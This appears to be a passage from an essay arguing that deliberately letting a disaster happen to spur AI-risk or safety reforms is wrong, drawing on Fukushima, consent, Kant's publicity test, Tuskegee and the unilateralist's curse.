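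People can also learn to fear the wrong thing. After the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant, Germany sped up the closure of its own reactors. Beck suggested that closing them all might be reasonable whether or not they were safer than Japan's, partly because it would solve the problem of what to do with used fuel. But Germany replaced much of the lost electricity by burning coal. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. The accident created pressure to act, but Germany's response probably killed more people than it saved.

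These cases do not show that disasters usually make things worse. The Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths led to a better drug law, and many other safety rules have a similar history. But most of those rules addressed a specific product with a known defect and a fairly obvious remedy. The AI break-ins of 2026 also led to specific repairs, but not to any binding American limit on the pace of development. People seem least likely to learn the right lesson from a disaster when experts still disagree about its cause and remedy, as they do about the risk of extinction from AI.

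### Consent, secrecy and authority

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne's rock climber example makes withholding protection look more acceptable than it usually is. The climber breaks a few bones in an early fall, but that fall may save her own life. The onlooker who withholds the chalk could also explain his reasons and let her decide. The villagers below the dam, by contrast, would die so that other people could live, and nobody has asked whether they agree to this.

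Consent can make deliberate harm acceptable. In 2021 British researchers put the virus that causes COVID-19 into the noses of 36 healthy young volunteers to learn how an infection develops. About half became infected, and none became seriously ill. The volunteers knew the risks and could refuse. The researchers had treatment ready and had chosen people who were unlikely to need it. Nobody could arrange an instructive disaster this way, because harm to people who had knowingly volunteered would be much less shocking.

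Supporters of letting a disaster happen might answer that everyone would agree to it in advance, but this argument depends on the risk being spread evenly. If the world's 8 billion people are all equally likely to be among the 10,000 victims, each has a 1.25 in a million chance of dying, roughly the risk of driving a couple of hundred miles. Many people would accept this in return for a larger reduction in their risk of dying in a global catastrophe. But real disasters happen in particular places. If all 10,000 victims live in one town of 50,000 people, each resident has a 20% chance of dying, which is 160,000 times as high, and the people who decide to let the disaster happen probably live somewhere else.

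The plan would also have to be secret. In 1795 Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if it would fail once its principle was made public. Kant's test has exceptions, such as an unannounced police raid on a kidnapper, but it fits this case well. If officials let the dam burst to teach a lesson and the public found out, the public would be angry at them and might ignore the other dams.

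Even a small chance of exposure can therefore make the plan do more harm than good. Suppose that letting 10,000 people die would lower the risk of extinction by 10 in a million if the cause stayed secret, but raise it by 40 in a million if the truth came out, because people would stop believing official warnings. With a world population of 8 billion, the plan would save lives on average only if the chance of exposure were below 17.5%. An estimate that low would be very optimistic when many people are involved and any of them might talk in the decades that follow.

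In 2018 the economists Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker estimated that news of the Tuskegee study made Black men distrust and avoid doctors, which reduced their life expectancy at age 45 by up to a year and a half. The estimate depends on how well they separated this effect from other changes in the 1970s. If it is roughly right, the loss of trust harmed far more people than the experiment itself did.

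The suspicion that a leader allowed a disaster can last for generations, even without proof. Some writers have accused President Franklin Roosevelt of knowing in advance about the 1941 Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor and letting it happen so that Americans would support entering the war. Most historians reject the accusation for lack of evidence. But even people who think the United States was right to enter the war treat the accusation as serious, and Roosevelt's defenders deny it rather than argue that the attack was worth its 2,400 deaths.

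It is also unclear who would have the authority to make such a decision. Acting alone is particularly risky when many people have the same opportunity, because only one of them has to overestimate the benefit. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the "unilateralist's curse" in 2016. Suppose 20 officials could each let a disaster happen that would do more harm than good, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it would do more good than harm. The chance that at least one of them lets it happen is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

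A parliament has more authority than a single official because voters can remove its members and courts can overrule them. It can openly decide how much risk to accept from dams, railways or AI systems, and any limit it sets will lead to some deaths. But it cannot openly vote to leave a particular village unprotected so that the deaths will persuade the country to repair its dams. A majority that wanted the repairs enough to vote for such a plan could vote to pay for the repairs instead.
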